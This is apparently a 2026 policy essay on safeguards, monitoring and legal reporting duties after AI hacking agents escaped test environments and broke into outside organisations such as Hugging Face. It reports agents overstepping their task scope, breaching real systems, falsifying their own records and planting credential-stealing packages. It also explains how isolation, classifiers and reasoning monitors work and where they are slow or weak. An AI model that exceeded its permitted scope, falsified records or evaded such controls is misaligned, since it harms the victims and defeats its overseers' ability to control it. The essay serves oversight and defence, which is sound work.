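A written scope is the easiest safeguard, since it takes the tester a few minutes. It helps with agents that would respect a boundary but don't check where it is, as Opus 4.7 failed to do. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in each prompt. It also wants testers to write boundaries as instructions. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas a statement that there is no internet would then be false and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

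Anthropic's replays are fairly good evidence for this rule, because an operator's note prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7 every time. The evidence is weaker for long runs, where reminders of scope soon lost their effect on Mythos 5. A scope would also have done little to stop the OpenAI agents that noted they were exceeding their task and carried on.

A test's scope can include a system that the tester has no right to attack. Before an agent touches a live system, the company that hosts the model could require proof that the customer controls that system. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already ask applicants to publish a code at the site's address. A similar check would stop an attacker who merely claims to be a hired tester, though not one who has already taken over the site. It would also have caught the error when Opus 4.7 confused a fictional company with a real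 one. Neither laboratory's August announcement includes such a check, and nobody has measured how it would affect misuse.

Most of the burden of the check would fall on honest testers. The client of a penetration test can publish a code in minutes, but a bug bounty has thousands of testers, so its owner would have to publish a machine-readable list of permitted systems. The check also cannot be enforced on anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

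Isolation protects outsiders even from an agent that ignores its instructions. Under Anthropic's new practices, hacking tests have no internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model, under close supervision, look for weaknesses in the isolation. OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network restriction. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline. OpenAI's tests were already supposed to be offline, so it wants a second layer in case one fails.

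The main drawback of isolation for the laboratories is delay. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and kept its riskier training environments closed for several weeks, and in late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. But some tests need the internet, as the UK AI Security Institute's did. Anthropic says it will work out with each outside evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope.

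Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task can be solved. OpenAI's case is good evidence for this rule, since most of the trouble came from tasks that no model had solved. The rule is hard to follow for people who design difficult benchmarks, because they have to find out whether a task that no model has solved is impossible or merely hard. Letting the agent abandon the task without penalty would take less work. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken.

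Contractors need their own rules. A contract can prevent misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and Irregular by naming one person to confirm, before each run, that the test environment is isolated. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to commit to its practices, but no independent body checks that they comply. A small evaluation company may find the checks expensive, so the laboratory that wants the test should pay for them.

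A contractor's employees may be the first to notice that a client's tests are unsafe. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, notes that California's main law on advanced AI does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation if they report a danger. Legislators removed contractors from the law's whistleblower provisions late in the process, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Restoring that protection would cost very little.

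### During the test

The harness or the network can block an action regardless of the prompt. Anthropic has built a classifier that checks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The decision does not depend on the agent's judgment of whether the target is real, which the models in Anthropic's incidents got wrong.

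OpenAI relies more on people. It now requires a monitor to read the models' written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Severe alerts page staff around the clock. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule addresses a failure that better detection would not have fixed. In June, OpenAI's staff received a warning and let the run continue. Under the new rule a run stops unless someone can show that it is harmless, so uncertainty no longer favours carrying on. Its weakness is speed. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have up to 30 more to decide. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions in 60 hours, so at their average pace they would get through

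17,600 / 60 ≈ 290 actions

in that hour. A control that blocks the action first avoids this, provided it recognises the action as dangerous.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to catch this type of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

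False alarms are acceptable here. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops one harmless run in a thousand. In the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, it would have stopped about 141 harmless runs and at most six that broke into a real organisation. That ratio is worse than the one for the hypothetical identity filter in the previous section, but the laboratory can repeat a wrongly stopped test, whereas a wrongly refused customer may be defending a hospital at the time.

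### Promises and measures in force

The two announcements mix finished work with plans. The statuses below are the companies' own, as of the end of August 2026:

| Stage | Company | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Anthropic | Written scope, no internet by default, isolation checks, solvable tasks | In force for its own and outside hacking tests |
| Before | Anthropic | Stronger isolation for its high-risk hacking tests | In force |
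| Before | OpenAI | Separate virtual machines and tighter network limits | Partly in force; work continuing |
| During | Anthropic | Classifier that blocks an escape attempt and ends the task | In force for its own hacking tests; a version for training is partly deployed |
| During | OpenAI | Monitoring of reasoning in training and tests with tools | Required for its strongest models |
| During | OpenAI | Pause if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert in 30 minutes | In force |
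| During | OpenAI | One tool to halt any evaluation across the company | In development |
| During | OpenAI | Fully automatic shutdown for severe problems | Goal |
| After | OpenAI | Rules on who can stop a run, tell affected parties and approve a restart | In development |
| After | Anthropic | Independent review by METR | Planned in August; agreement since signed |
| All | Anthropic | Similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without safeguards | Promised |

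Anthropic's practices for outside partners apply to hacking tests. The agent that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police was doing an exercise in using ordinary web pages, so a rule limited to hacking tests would not have applied. A better criterion is whether the agent can reach other people's systems.

Both companies can also change these rules at any time. A laboratory that falls behind its rivals would be tempted to shorten the checks, and the organisations the checks protect would have no say.

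### After a break-in

A laboratory that finds it has entered someone's system should tell the owner directly, before it understands the whole incident. The owner may need to replace passwords that day, and may have legal duties to its own customers that it cannot meet until it knows about the break-in. Early notice may cause the laboratory some embarrassment and lead to an occasional false alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic both began telling owners within three days of discovering the break-ins. OpenAI's planned response rules mention notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with OpenAI.

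If a laboratory preserves its logs, investigators can still discover months later what happened. Anthropic could find and replay its old incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. The laboratory pays for storage, but the transcripts may also contain victims' private data, so it should restrict who can read them. It should also keep them where the agents cannot alter them, because METR found that some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records.

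Independent review guards against a company's wish to explain an incident in its own favour. METR corrected OpenAI's first account of what the agents were trying to do. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The review is therefore useful as a study of the agents but provides little information about the company. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required annual audits by outsiders, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the law that the state passed the next year does not require them.

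Victims have had to ask for compensation. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences. OpenAI published a technical report a month later. A smaller company would have less influence over OpenAI, and courts may not compensate it for purely financial losses in a negligence case.

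A laboratory could instead promise in advance to pay the reasonable costs of investigation and repair, whether or not anyone was careless. If each break-in cost $1 million, the hypothetical figure used earlier, this promise would have added about $43 to the cost of each of Anthropic's runs. That seems affordable, and the promise would give the laboratory a financial reason to check that its tests are isolated. Neither company's August announcement includes such a promise.

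### Did American law require a report?

Bailey (2026) claims in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the Hugging Face break-in would not have had to be reported under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. This is mostly right, but Bailey is more certain about California than the statute justifies.

The Californian law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53. It applies to developers of "frontier models", trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines four kinds of incident:

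| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or takes a model's weights, and death or injury results | No. Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Almost certainly not. The known harm is far too small |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
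| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception category has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is narrower than Mission Local implies when it describes the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can exploit a given flaw. OpenAI did not design it to find out whether agents would falsify records or get around its controls, so the exception probably does not apply.

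Some agents falsified records. Whether that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, though OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that public data do not show whether the main model in the attack exceeded the computing threshold. The paper also recommends changes to SB 53.

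California's officials took Bailey's view. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Both he and Bailey spoke before 26 August, when METR published its findings about falsified records. Although those findings would give a cautious developer good reason to report, a reluctant one could still defend not reporting. The rule works badly in that case because it leaves so much to the developer's judgement.

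The gap is deliberate. According to the Assembly committee analysis, late amendments limited some of the reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm.

The answer is probably much the same in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 inspired both states' frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that both have enacted incident reporting. The accounting firm KPMG, in a comparison of the three laws, gives a definition under which access to a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. New York's law is not due to take effect until January 2027. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override all three states' rules on incident reporting.

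None of California's reporting rules would have helped Hugging Face directly. Reports go to the state, which may pass them to other agencies but has no duty to tell the victim. The public gets an anonymised annual summary.

### European duties

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Union's AI Office. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty is separate from Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as medical devices. The draft guidance that the law firm Freshfields describes is about Article 73.

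It is less clear whether Article 55 required the report. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property seems to fit, but LawAI explains that "property" here appears to mean physical objects, and agents copied Hugging Face's data without breaking any machines.

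The European Commission interprets the duty more broadly. Its guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that requires it to report breaches its models led to, directly or indirectly. Neither document binds a court. LawAI argues that both should cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since the guidelines give the example of a model copying itself out of the system it runs on. This reading is sensible, because regulators who hear only about attacks on models would miss most of the incidents in 2026.

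The main model behind the attack was also internal, and the Act applies most clearly to models on the European market. But GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the intrusion began. That gave the AI Office much stronger grounds to require a report, whereas an attack by internal models alone could go unreported.

The duty already appears uncertain in practice. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission tries to encourage reports by stating that they are not an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one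 reason not to report, but it does not clarify the definition.

### Which incidents should count?

California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition that would cover losses of control like OpenAI's. OpenAI once opposed California's SB 53 but now wants the law to apply to models in training and evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, quotes the company's proposed test, which would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

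That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not the events of June and early July, when agents took over a service inside OpenAI's own network. LawAI proposes that developers report any case in which a model circumvents their controls or autonomously carries out a cyberattack, whether or not harm results. The proposal also covers near misses and would apply to all of a large developer's models, however much computing went into them. An investigator can establish whether most of these events happened, so the developer has less room to argue about risk.

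The broader definition is better for outsiders because it covers the earlier events, which could have given a warning. The deadline also matters. If OpenAI had counted the agents' activity as discovered on 27 June, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. New York's law will allow 72 hours, which would have meant a report by 30 June. Even then, the state office would have had only eleven days to understand the report and act before the attack began. LawAI therefore also wants the office to have the power to demand records, question staff and publish what it finds.

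Under a broad duty to report, developers would send many reports of small problems, and a state office with few technical staff could miss the serious ones, much as maintainers struggle with bulk bug reports. Requiring a short first notice, and a full report only for the more serious cases, would reduce the burden.

### What a report should contain

SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These details are enough to keep a register of incidents but not to learn why they happened.

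*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in aviation and similar fields. It looks for causes in how developers built the system, in the circumstances of the task, and in the agent's own errors of understanding or decision. Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7 had all three kinds of cause, so a report on only one would lead to only one repair. The set-up did not state the scope, the fictional target shared a name with a real company, and the model assumed that it had permission.

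They recommend that investigators get activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. For an agent that has reached an outsider, a useful report would therefore include:

- when the activity began, and when someone noticed it, stopped it and told the owner;
- the model and harness, and which safeguards were off;
- the task, instructions and scope exactly as the agent received them;
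- the tools, accounts and network access that the agent had;
- which systems it entered, what it read, changed or copied, and where any copies are now;
- earlier warnings, and who decided what to do about them.

The last item in Ezell and colleagues' framework would have exposed OpenAI's decision in June more directly than any other. The developer should also keep the agents' written reasoning as evidence for investigators, but leave it out of the report itself because it may reveal victims' passwords or unrepaired flaws. LawAI's proposal would require developers to preserve such evidence for five years.

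### When several people find the same flaw

An agent that finds a flaw legitimately creates another problem for outsiders, which is how long to keep it secret. At the rediscovery rate that Lbath and colleagues cite, 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4%

during a 90-day wait. Secrecy at that rate costs almost nothing.

By October 2026, three parties had reported the same flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, within six weeks. One case cannot give a new rate, especially one that drew attention because several parties found it. If such cases turn out to be common, though, the rate of 1.4% is probably too low. Linux maintainers have asked reporters to treat bugs found with AI as public. If one person's agent can find a bug, other people's agents probably can too, and reporters who write in private cannot see that someone has already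 sent the same report.

That argument is strongest for minor bugs, where secrecy mostly creates duplicate work, but it goes too far for severe flaws. If honest finders discover the same flaw independently, an attacker could find it too, but publishing it tells every attacker. Attackers who use a flaw often do so within days of its disclosure, before most operators can install a patch, so a hospital would rather the flaw stayed unpublished, even if some attackers might already know about it.

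A better rule would keep the private period but make its length depend on evidence that others know of the flaw. The maintainer could start with the usual deadline and shorten it when a second party independently reports the flaw, since it is evidently less secret than assumed. This would be harder on maintainers, who would have less time when reports are arriving fastest. Repairs have not become noticeably faster, so with shorter deadlines more flaws would also be published without a patch unless someone pays for the repairs.

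### Paying for fixes

Most bug bounties pay for finding flaws. That made sense when finding them was the difficult part, but agents have made it much easier, and paying for each accepted report now attracts more reports than maintainers can check. The reports curl received improved after it stopped paying, but models also improved over the same months, so it is hard to know how much difference ending the payments made.

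Paying for fixes directs money to the work that is short of people. By November 2026, maintainers had not yet patched

5,087 − 629 = 4,458

of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If each took ten hours to check, repair and release, at $100 an hour, the whole backlog would cost about $4.5 million. Both figures are guesses, and some of the reports describe bugs that maintainers consider harmless. Still, the total is small for companies that sell these models, and they gain customers and publicity from the findings.

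However, a reward for every patch would attract bad patches, which curl has already received without offering such a reward. Payment should depend on the maintainer accepting the patch, and the maintainer should receive part of the money for reviewing it. Contributors should get nothing for fixing flaws they introduced. Some maintainers lack time rather than money, and paying them will help only if it lets them give up other work or bring in someone they trust.

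Bounties for reporting vulnerabilities still suit live services and closed software. An outsider cannot repair a hospital's booking system, and only the owner can decide when to change it. If the hospital stopped paying for reports, some finders would look for another buyer.

### Would strict rules drive out independent researchers?

A large laboratory can afford lawyers, monitoring staff and insurance, but a student who finds flaws at weekends cannot. If every user of an agent had to meet OpenAI's new standards, the student would either stop looking for flaws or ignore the rules, and criminals would carry on as before. The loss of such students' work could be considerable, since first-time finders received most of the credits for flaws in 2026.

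This objection is a good reason not to make the rules uniform. They can instead depend on how much danger the work poses to other people. Someone who searches a copy of Tally, the imaginary spreadsheet library, on an offline machine puts no outsider at risk and needs no permission. A tester with permission to examine a live website needs a written scope, a log and a way to stop the agent, all of which a free harness can supply. Only organisations that run powerful agents thousands of times with the agents' safeguards off need round-the-clock monitoring and outside review. SB 53's reporting duty already exempts the student, because it applies only to developers who train very large models.

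A statutory safe harbour would also protect independent researchers who test in good faith, if they met specified conditions. In most countries, these researchers depend on the owner promising not to take legal action or on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. Portugal recently exempted researchers who report flaws at once and delete the data, and Belgium has had a similar exemption since 2023.

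A safe harbour tied to conduct suits agents in one respect, because a harness can log everything the agent does. A researcher could show a court which records the agent opened and when it stopped. The law would have to require a log that neither the agent nor the researcher could alter. It could also require the harness to stop the agent from changing data or moving into other systems. The exemption would then depend on limits set before the test rather than on the agent's judgement during it.

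Some criminals will claim the exemption, as opponents warn, but to qualify they must report the flaw promptly and give up the data, which leaves little to steal or sell. The objection from owners is harder to answer. A safe harbour without consent lets a stranger decide how much risk the hospital's patients should run, and a crash harms them even if the researcher followed every rule. The safe harbour should therefore cover only tests that a careful person could carry out without opening strangers' records or endangering the service, such as checking whether one of the researcher's own accounts can access another. Anything riskier should still require the hospital's agreement.

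Laboratories whose agents break into systems outside a test need a different kind of protection. LawAI suggests a safe harbour for reporting, as in aviation, where someone who reports an incident promptly avoids a penalty. This would make it easier for a laboratory to admit a break-in that nobody else has noticed. The safe harbour should protect the laboratory from the regulator's fine for the incident it reports, but the victim should still be able to recover its costs.
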